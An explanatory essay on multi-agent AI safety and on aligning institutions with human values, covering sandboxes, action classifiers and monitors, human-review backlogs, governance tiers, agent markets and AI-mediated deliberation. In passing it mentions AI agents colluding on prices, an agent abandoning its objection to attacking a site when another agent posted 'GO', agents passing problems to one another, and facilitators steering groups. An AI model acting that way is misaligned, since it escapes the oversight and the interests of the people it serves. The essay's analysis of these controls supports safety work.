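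Fitting a standard statistical model to the same measurements would give a more precise answer, but possibly a wrong one. Bhardwaj and colleagues construct two patterns of failure with the same failure rates for every single agent and every pair, but all three agents succeed on the same job 39.2% of the time under one pattern and 33.0% under the other. A model that always assumes the first pattern will converge on 39.2% even when the truth is 33.0%, and more data will narrow the uncertainty around that wrong estimate.

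A supplier that can run the whole team on every test job can count how often the team keeps its rule, instead of inferring this from pairs. Bhardwaj and colleagues provide a simpler certificate for this case, along with a version for teams that watch the results as they come in and stop when they have seen enough. Stopping this way would invalidate an ordinary test.

### A thousand agents on one proof

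The largest published example of a team working under such checks comes from mathematics. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete proof of the theorem in which a computer verified every step. Claude agents wrote the proof in the language Lean. Two months later, Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported a second run at Anthropic with far more agents and much less help.

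| | September report | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for formal proofs | A shared database and code repository |
| Direction | A researcher | One lead agent with 999 helpers |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents produced | About 6 billion tokens (word fragments) | About 2 billion |
| Length of proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million |

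These savings don't show that a thousand agents are better than dozens, or that the special platform was unnecessary. The second team ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas the first had already proved. It also got a list of 60 statements to prove, ending with the theorem itself, and a one-sentence sketch of the proof. Martin calls it a toy experiment.

The team's design is more instructive than its speed. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, a sealed-off virtual computer with no internet access, and could reach the shared database and the repository only through a gateway. A classifier checked every command and file change before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed each action afterwards. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. This coordination matters because in early attempts at the first proof, the agents had lost track of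 the project and stopped working together effectively. Separate machines also solved the shortages of memory, disk space or processing power that had forced more than half of the runs to stop or restart when Anthropic put 100 agents on one machine.

Formal mathematics is close to an ideal case for assume-guarantee reasoning. One agent can prove a theorem assuming a lemma holds while another proves the lemma, and Lean checks both proofs without sharing a language model's blind spots. The energy supplier has no such checker for most of what it cares about. Lean checks only that a proof is correct, so Anthropic relied on the sandboxes, the classifier and the monitor to keep agents within their permissions.

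### When the people can't keep up

Anthropic's run is evidence that automatic checks need not slow a team down. Human checks, however, can require many people. If each of 1,000 agents took one action a minute and a person needed ten seconds to check an action, one person could check only 6 of the 1,000 actions each minute, and the team would need 167 people to check them all.

A classifier can refer only the doubtful actions to a person. If it refers one in 1,000, the person gets one a minute and can keep up. If it refers one in 100, ten arrive each minute, the person clears six, and the backlog grows by 240 an hour. The supplier could make the classifier less sensitive, but then more violations would go through unseen.

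The handling of the backlog is therefore an important part of the design. If unanswered requests go through after a time limit, actions will go ahead without review whenever the team is busy. If requests wait for an answer, the agents can work only as fast as the people reviewing them, and managers will feel pressure to approve faster. A sensible compromise is to let reversible actions proceed, make irreversible ones wait, and pause the whole team when the queue reaches a set limit. The supplier's agents could then draft letters without waiting, but could not send one until the officer had released it.

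Approving whole batches reduces the number of decisions, but it can also make them meaningless, as it did when the manager read five letters out of 2,000. The officer can review better with less reading if she gets information relevant to the rule. A one-page report could show how many households the data agent removed, how many more the reviewer found, and which ones the two disagreed about. She would learn more from five disagreements than from 50 well-written letters. The supplier can also test her review by planting registered households in the list, as an auditor would plant errors in a benefits office.

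A second model and a second source add computing and maintenance costs, and the officer will sometimes hold a batch that was fine. The supplier might reasonably skip most of these measures for a newsletter and keep them for letters that could lead someone to fear for their life. A hazard analysis such as STPA can help the supplier decide which jobs need them.

### Who is responsible for what?

All the supplier's measures so far depend on its control over every agent in the team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, classifies deployments by how far that control extends. The examples in the table apply the report's three tiers to the supplier.

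| Tier | Example | What the supplier can change alone |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Its own agents write to customers | Every instruction, permission and check |
| Federated governance: several organisations share agreed rules | Its agent negotiates repayment plans with debt charities' agents on a shared platform | Its own agent, and whether to join |
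| Open environment: no central authority | Customers' own agents contact it over the internet | Its own agent, and how it responds |

Each tier adds new kinds of failure and puts more of the remedies beyond the supplier's control. On the shared platform, the supplier can't write its medical rule into a charity's agent, so it has to get the rule into the platform's terms, and someone has to check that the members follow it. Reid and colleagues aim to identify who can act on each risk, and to describe the gap where no existing body can.

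The 2026 consensus report from Singapore came out of a meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies. Its companion report on agents groups ten principles by stage, from design through testing to operation. Several match the supplier's measures. "Least privilege" means giving an agent only the access its task requires, which is why the writer sees only the cleaned list. "Interruptibility" and "human oversight" describe the officer's power to hold the batch. "Multi-agent stability" is among the principles for testing and deployment, so a company should consider it before its agents start work. But the Singapore report lists multi-agent systems among the areas where practice is least settled and research is still under way.

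The Australian tiers are the better starting point for a company because they show which measures it can take. The company can then use the ten principles as a checklist for the agents it controls. Neither document is law. The Australian report makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything, and the Singapore report is a statement of expert agreement.

The Singapore report spreads responsibility across model developers, the organisations that deploy the models, cloud providers and open-source projects. This is realistic, since the supplier can't retrain its model and the developer knows nothing about the medical register. But shared responsibility among companies could fail as it did among the coding agents, each of which left a problem to another. The supplier can reduce this risk by naming who is responsible for each row of its contract table. The developer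 might be responsible for whether the model follows lines of authority, the cloud provider for keeping sandboxes isolated from each other, and the supplier's officer for the release of each batch.

Reid and colleagues concentrate on dealings between agents and leave out failures in which a person breaks the agreed rules. That keeps the subject manageable, but a manager who pressures the officer to release the letters to meet a debt target is as real a danger as a careless data agent. Contracts between agents can't prevent such pressure, so the supplier would have to protect the officer's independence in her terms of employment, and perhaps give her a way to report the pressure to a regulator.

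## How can markets and institutions be aligned with what people value?

An energy supplier can stop its own agents from sending a warning to the wrong homes, but it can't change what its rivals do, what investors reward or what the law allows. Several groups of researchers therefore want to change these conditions as well as the AI. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest proposal, which is to simultaneously align AI systems and institutions with what people value. The "stack" runs from individual users through AI systems and companies to markets and governments.

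### How a wish for friends becomes revenue

Suppose two people move to a new city and join a social network to make friends. One finds a choir through it and from then on opens the app once a week. The other finds nobody and scrolls for two hours every night. The second person counts as the success under both the recommender's measure, engagement, and the company's, daily active users. Investors see only quarterly revenue, and the second person contributes more to that too.

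Edelman and colleagues describe the same path, from a desire for connection to engagement, then to daily users, then to revenue. Each measure drops some information about what the user wanted, so nobody higher up can tell the choir member from a customer who has lost interest.

They give two more reasons why such problems last. People may have no way to express a goal they share. Debates about schools, for example, tend to focus on test scores, and a wish for creative or well-rounded citizens never gets onto the agenda. The second reason is that regulation takes years or decades, while the technology changes much faster.

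### Why not record preferences, or write values down?

Economists usually represent what someone wants as a *preference ordering*, a ranking of the options. Edelman and colleagues object that a ranking doesn't include the reasons for it. Someone who puts work before family has the same ranking whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. An early draft by the Full Stack Alignment Task Force adds that, under standard economic models, people count as fulfilling their preferences even while doomscrolling. Rankings also don't help settle disputes. If one group ranks free speech above content moderation and another does the reverse, neither has given the other an argument to answer.

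Some economists correct for this by leaving out choices made under addiction or other distorting conditions. Edelman and colleagues reply that someone still has to judge which conditions distort a choice, and that judgement can't be derived from the ranking. They are right, but this is a reason to add to preferences rather than discard them.

AI developers increasingly write values down as text, as in Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, but such text can be ambiguous. If someone asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI told to "be helpful" could follow that instruction by supplying them, refusing, or explaining the concepts. Free text can also include slogans such as "Family Values", which may sum up a considered position or merely signal membership of a political camp, and whoever controls the wording can exploit that ambiguity.

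This criticism is stronger against bare principles than against written documents in general. Edelman and colleagues exempt law because it comes with precedents and procedures for interpretation, and a developer's specification can also give reasons and examples. Only an experiment could establish whether a structured record of values makes a model more consistent than a well-written text does, and Edelman and colleagues don't report one.

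### What a thick model of value contains

A *thick model of value* is a structured record that separates what people value from passing wants and keeps the reasons. Edelman and colleagues compare it to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not its content. They describe four kinds of restriction, which a model can combine:

- **Subject.** A value has to be part of living well. "Acquiring wealth" doesn't qualify, because people want money for the sake of something else.
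- **Practice.** A rule counts as a norm only if a community actually accepts it, and a value has to come from facing real moral situations.
- **Fitness.** Honesty qualifies because it is useful to many people in many circumstances.
- **Improvement.** A new value should correct an error or omission in an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might settle on respect for the other person, which explains when each should win.

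The best-developed example is *Moral Graph Elicitation*. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a good response. Some who began with "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" went on to mention whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. A preference survey would have produced a ranking of the two outcomes, and a request for free text would have produced "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

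Participants then judge whether someone who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. Each judgement adds an arrow to a graph, and an algorithm uses the arrows to pick the winning values. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value had not won.

That figure is impressive for such a divisive question, but it measures acceptance, and the method doesn't include getting ChatGPT to act on the winning values. The interview also isn't neutral. A participant who thinks obeying scripture is part of living well may feel that the interview turned her conviction into something milder. The researchers decided what would count as a value, and a company that used the method would have the same power. Publishing the questions and letting a rival organisation repeat the interviews would at least expose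 a biased result.

Großmann objects that a fair process only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining fairness. But the second problem may be easier, since far more people accepted this process than would agree with each other about abortion.

A harder problem is that an AI system can change the values by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. The fourth restriction gives Edelman and colleagues a partial defence, since a change counts as progress only if it corrects something. But people can also give reasons for a change that a persuasive AI talked them into, especially if an AI conducts the interview.

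A comparison group would help measure the shift. Suppose half of a news app's readers initially prefer funny stories to serious ones. After a year, 70% of readers whose feed favours funny stories prefer them, compared with 55% of readers who got a random mix. The feed accounts for about 15 points of the change, and the company shouldn't take those points as evidence that it gave readers what they wanted. This method only works while some people remain outside the system's influence, so it would fail if AI changed a whole culture.

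### Five uses, and what exists so far

Edelman and colleagues propose five areas for thick models, two of them at the level of institutions.

| Area | A failure it should prevent | Proposal | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants that protect users' values | An engaging assistant makes vulnerable people dependent on it | Ask what a user means by "health" before optimising anything | Researchers have tested ways to elicit values, but not whether the values guide an assistant reliably |
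| Agents that understand norms | A moderator bans minority users who have reclaimed a slur | Learn norms from how a group behaves | Formal models of norm learning |
| Negotiation | Agents escalate a trade dispute into sanctions and cyberattacks | Agents commit to values that others can check | Proposal |
| The economy | AI companions crowd out human company | Pay companies for the good they do their customers | Proposal |
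| Democratic regulation | A company's AI gets permits for a project before the people it displaces can respond | AI representatives reason from a record of citizens' values | Proposal that builds on Moral Graph Elicitation |

Edelman and colleagues themselves call thick models "still mostly theoretical", with "few existing implementations".

The economic proposal is the most concrete of the untested ones. An AI *market intermediary* would bargain for a large group of customers and pay suppliers according to how much those customers benefited, by their own standards. Suppose a news app earns $3 a month per reader from a feed that maximises engagement, and would earn $2.40 from one that follows readers' values. An app that switched alone would lose a fifth of its revenue to rivals that didn't. But if 100,000 readers each paid the intermediary $1 a month, the intermediary could pay the app the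 missing 60 cents per reader and spend the rest on measuring the results.

This would protect early adopters from competition if enough readers paid. But a better-informed town also benefits people who don't subscribe, so many would probably let others pay. Edelman and colleagues list such shared benefits as an open question. Measurement is also difficult, because if an app's income depends on a survey of its readers' well-being, its owners have a reason to coax cheerful answers out of those readers.

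### Letting law and custom fill the gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) assumes that nobody can write down a complete objective, however good the format. It compares an AI's objective with a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every possible situation, and nobody writes one. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Contracts are incomplete because the parties can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court can't verify some facts. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, planning to renegotiate or let a court decide when more is known.

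People manage anyway because law and custom supply *implied terms*. A robot rewarded for each box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human mover paid the same way would walk around the vase, because she expects that if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

Programming the robot never to break vases would not be enough. The boxes might contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, in which case nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI that can predict whether the community around it would condemn an action and count that against the action, rather than AI with one community's norms built in.

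Language models have made the prediction much easier since 2018, but they don't always give it enough weight. For example, an agent attacking Hugging Face dropped its own objection because another agent posted "GO".

The approach also inherits the faults of the community. If a town's police ignore the harassment of a minority, an AI that predicts sanctions will learn that harassment is acceptable, so the people with the power to punish define the norms. Courts can sometimes help by overruling a local custom. Another advantage of a thick model is that it accounts for whether a norm is justified as well as whether people enforce it.

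Economists who study contracts also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less teaching of creative problem-solving, so it may do better to pay a fixed salary. An intermediary that paid news apps based on a well-being survey would face the same problem, and might do better if only a small part of the payment depended on the survey.

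### One news app, two approaches

A local news app has four stories to rank for a reader. In an interview, she says she reads the news to keep her children safe and to take part in the town's decisions.

| Story | Clicks per 100 readers | Her values | Law and custom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rumour that the local bank is about to fail | 12 | Lower: she can't rely on it | Block: spreading it could start a panic |
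| The name of a 15-year-old suspected of assault | 10 | Higher: it seems relevant to safety | Block: many places protect young suspects |
| The eighth burglary this month, accurately reported | 9 | Lower: it tells her nothing she can use | No objection |
| Why the council is closing the library | 4 | Higher: she could still object | No objection |

A feed that maximises clicks shows the stories in this order. A feed that follows her values leads with the suspect's name and the library. A feed that respects law and custom drops the first two stories and leads with the burglary. The approaches differ most over the suspect's name, where her interests conflict with the suspect's, and over the burglary story, which breaks no rule but does her no good. A complete thick model would include norms as well as values, so it might also protect the suspect. But Moral Graph Elicitation, the part researchers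 have tried, collects only values.

The contract approach can still demote the burglary by weakening the reward for clicks. Suppose an editor makes a rough estimate of how much each story adds to readers' trust, and the app ranks stories by

score = *w* × clicks + trust

The burglary adds 0 to trust and the library adds 4. The burglary scores higher when *w* is 1 (9 to 8), but the library scores higher when *w* is 0.5 (6 to 4.5). Putting less weight on the thing that the app measures well is enough to change the ranking, even without a better measure of trust.

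The two approaches would also change the company in different ways. Edelman and colleagues would change how the app earns its money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest making the algorithm account for more of the owner's interests. They cite Facebook's acknowledgement that chasing short-term engagement can damage long-term engagement, and propose that its algorithms account for everything that users and advertisers, "and hence Facebook", care about. This works when a harmful feed eventually costs the owner money, but not when the feed harms the public and stays profitable. That case would require a different source of income or a new law.

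### Designing markets for AI agents

People developed laws and customs for human traders, but AI agents can make thousands of deals before a person notices the first. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a huge economy of agents is likely to emerge by accident, with nothing to stop its failures from spreading to people outside it. It cites the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have triggered a sudden market collapse. One safeguard would be a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. But no firm or country can set up such a barrier alone, because trade would go to those without one.

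They also suggest using auctions to settle conflicts between users. Each user's agent gets the same budget of tokens, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Asha and Ben each have 100 tokens and want the last room at a beach hotel. The room is worth 60 tokens to Asha and 35 to Ben, so Ben's agent drops out at 35 and Asha's pays 36. Asha now has the room and 64 tokens, and Ben has 100 tokens. Ben wouldn't swap, since the room and 64 tokens are worth only 99 tokens to him. The result passes Dworkin's *envy test*, in which nobody prefers what another person ended up with.

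Equal budgets don't guarantee this if one agent is worse than the other. Suppose Ben's agent overestimates how much he values the room, bids up to 70, and wins at 61. Ben then has 39 tokens and a room worth 35 to him, for a total of 74, while Asha still has her 100 tokens. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite preliminary evidence that more capable agents negotiate better deals for their users. Richer people could buy better agents and use them to become even richer. The auction also doesn't account for anyone without an agent.

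A market like this needs a way to verify who is taking part, or one person could claim 1,000 budgets with 1,000 fake users. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some transactions should require proof that a unique human stands behind an account. Agents would also carry digital credentials. For example, a marketplace might sign a statement that a selling agent completed its past deals. A buyer's agent could check the signature before trusting the seller, though the buyer would still have to trust the marketplace.

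Reputation also has weaknesses. A seller could build a good reputation by being honest in 1,000 small deals, then cheat in one large one. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose a separate record for each kind of task, so that a good record in fixing bugs wouldn't count towards security audits. They leave open how newcomers could earn a reputation and how to prevent manipulation.

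Some legal scholars want the state to register agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes Werbach's scheme, in which basic registration gives an agent an identifier. Standard registration also records the agent's function, its access to data and who is responsible for it, and offers legal protections in return. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more compulsory scheme. Agents that take economically significant actions would need credentials, businesses would have to check them, and businesses that failed to do so could share the liability for harm. The credential need not reveal the user's identity to the other party, though investigators could find it out. Rewards would attract honest firms, but a fraudster will register only if unregistered agents can't do business. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, sparing small firms a cost that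 large ones can absorb more easily.

When several agents cause harm together, a court may be unable to tell which one is at fault. Tomašev and colleagues would treat a coordinated group of agents as a single accountable entity, much like a company. But the group may have no money to pay damages, so its deployers would have to provide it in advance. *Law at the Speed of AI* includes a bond in its registration scheme.

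*Institutional AI* (2026) focuses on enforcement. It proposes a public list of rules and a program that monitors agents, logs every violation and imposes sanctions. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, applies the idea to collusion in simulated markets where sellers choose how much to produce. In contrast to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, it advises against relying on agents to follow norms voluntarily. It argues that agents do respond to incentives, so the rules should make violations unprofitable.

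In the earlier example, each of the three shops earned $150 a day more by keeping its price at $15 than it would have under full competition. If a monitor detects the collusion on one day in five, the fine must exceed $750 to make collusion unprofitable. The monitor must also distinguish collusion from fierce competition, or it will punish the competition it was meant to protect.

These rules would matter more if very general abilities first appeared in a network of specialised agents rather than in one model. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, and *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) points out that checking each agent would then leave the network unchecked. There is still little evidence on whether any of these institutions would work in a real market. Tomašev and colleagues recommend small supervised trials, such as having agents manage a university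 campus's electricity or a farming district's water.

### Can AI help people decide together?

Someone has to choose the rules for such a market, and a public decision would be harder for the largest companies to capture. But good discussion is slow and rarely includes many people. The best-known attempt to improve it with AI is Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine*. Participants write down their opinions, and one language model drafts statements that the group might share. A second model predicts how strongly each person would endorse each draft. The group then criticises the leading draft, and the system revises it.

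DeepMind's experiments involved more than 5,000 people in the UK. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases. AI-mediated discussions reduced disagreement, while unmediated ones did not. The preference is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, but an AI that only matched human mediators would still allow many more groups to have a mediator.

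Less disagreement isn't always a good sign. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that support tended to grow more for majority positions than for minority ones, although the revised statements included minority criticisms. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) discusses Volpe's argument that a system built to find consensus may undermine people's freedom to work out their views through discussion. A mediator could partly address this objection by publishing the main dissent next to the shared statement.

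Results from other trials are mixed. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) studied 1,173 Americans deliberating in 391 small groups. In some groups, each person first talked to a chatbot that helped them reflect without steering them towards a view. These groups' discussions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher on quality than those of groups that did no reflection, so a typical chatbot group would rank above about 62% of the groups that did none. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than those of groups whose members reflected without AI. The benefit was greatest where people disagreed.

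*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes two studies in which 879 people, in groups of three, divided real money between charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly improve consensus or make participation more equal, and it measurably steered the groups, but participants still preferred it. Whoever runs the facilitator could therefore influence a decision without losing the group's goodwill, which is a good reason to measure steering directly rather than rely on satisfaction surveys.

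It may also matter whether an AI facilitator addresses the whole group or helps individuals. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 414 people did a task where information about the best candidate was spread across the group. An AI that addressed the whole group was best at bringing out this information, while one that helped individuals was better at turning what the group knew into the right choice. Combining the two might do both, but the experiment didn't test that.

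Even with a tireless mediator, people have to read, write and come back, so their attention limits how many can take part. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. In *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026), discussions among language models scored almost as high for quality as discussions among people (2.94 and 2.98 on a four-point scale). But before discussion, the models' opinions were only about a third as far apart as people's (6.5 compared with 18.8). Such representatives might therefore argue well but leave out most of the disagreement they were supposed to settle.

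Participants had similar doubts at an August 2026 event on "reverse alignment", an agenda for redesigning institutions to suit AI. RadicalxChange's *On Reverse Alignment* reports that several discussion groups independently asked how an AI that represents someone could stay faithful to that person's views. A minority wanted to organise without advanced AI. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* also describes a study of 1,850 Germans, which found that people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. Using AI to widen participation could therefore discourage some people from taking part.

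Public bodies mostly use AI for less ambitious tasks, to help people take part rather than to speak for them. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026) summarises 50 cases from 22 countries, in which the most common uses were making sense of large numbers of comments, answering citizens' questions and translating.

Leighninger (2026) observes in *What Makes Deliberative Democracy Actually Move Policy* that excellent deliberative processes often produce thoughtful recommendations that have no effect on policy, while more modest processes sometimes influence it. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, but how many of the 35 the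 county adopts will matter more. A government could commit beforehand to accepting each recommendation or publicly explaining why not, which would also make it easier to tell whether the assembly had any influence.

### Limits on AI, and more power for people

Kulveit and colleagues worry that people could lose influence even if no AI misbehaves, and they propose two groups of remedies. The first would limit AI's role. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI's ownership of assets, and tax AI revenue progressively to support people and subsidise human participation in important sectors. The second would strengthen people's role through faster and more representative democratic processes, AI outputs that people can understand, AI delegates that advocate for their users, and better forecasting tools.

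They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, because each means giving up some benefit of AI, which creates a reason to evade it. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One restricts AI and grows by 2% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 7%. After 20 years, the second economy is 2.6 times as large as the first, so the country whose citizens have less influence is also the more powerful one. An agreement between the leading countries could prevent this, but the more benefit each gives up, the more tempted it is to cheat.

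Limits that cost little are easier to keep. For example, making a named person accountable for a bank's lending system would not be expensive, so rivals would gain little by escaping the rule. Requiring a person to approve every loan would be expensive. This suggests starting with limits on decisions that are few, important and hard to reverse.

Stronger democratic control has risks too. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that direct democracy would serve citizens better in the long run, since it would leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural changes. They call for research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to preserve human values and agency in a whole society of people and machines. They admit that nobody yet has a compelling vision of such a society.

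A remedy in one part of society can also shift the burden to another. For example, taxing AI companies to support people who have lost their wages would leave those people dependent on the state, and regulating AI-made media to protect culture would give the state power over what people read and watch.

How the state distributes the money therefore matters as well as how much it distributes. It could give citizens shares in AI companies instead of a yearly payment. A government can cut a payment in its next budget, but it would have to seize private property to take back the shares. That protection depends on strong courts, so it would be wise to give out the shares while governments still need their citizens' work and taxes.
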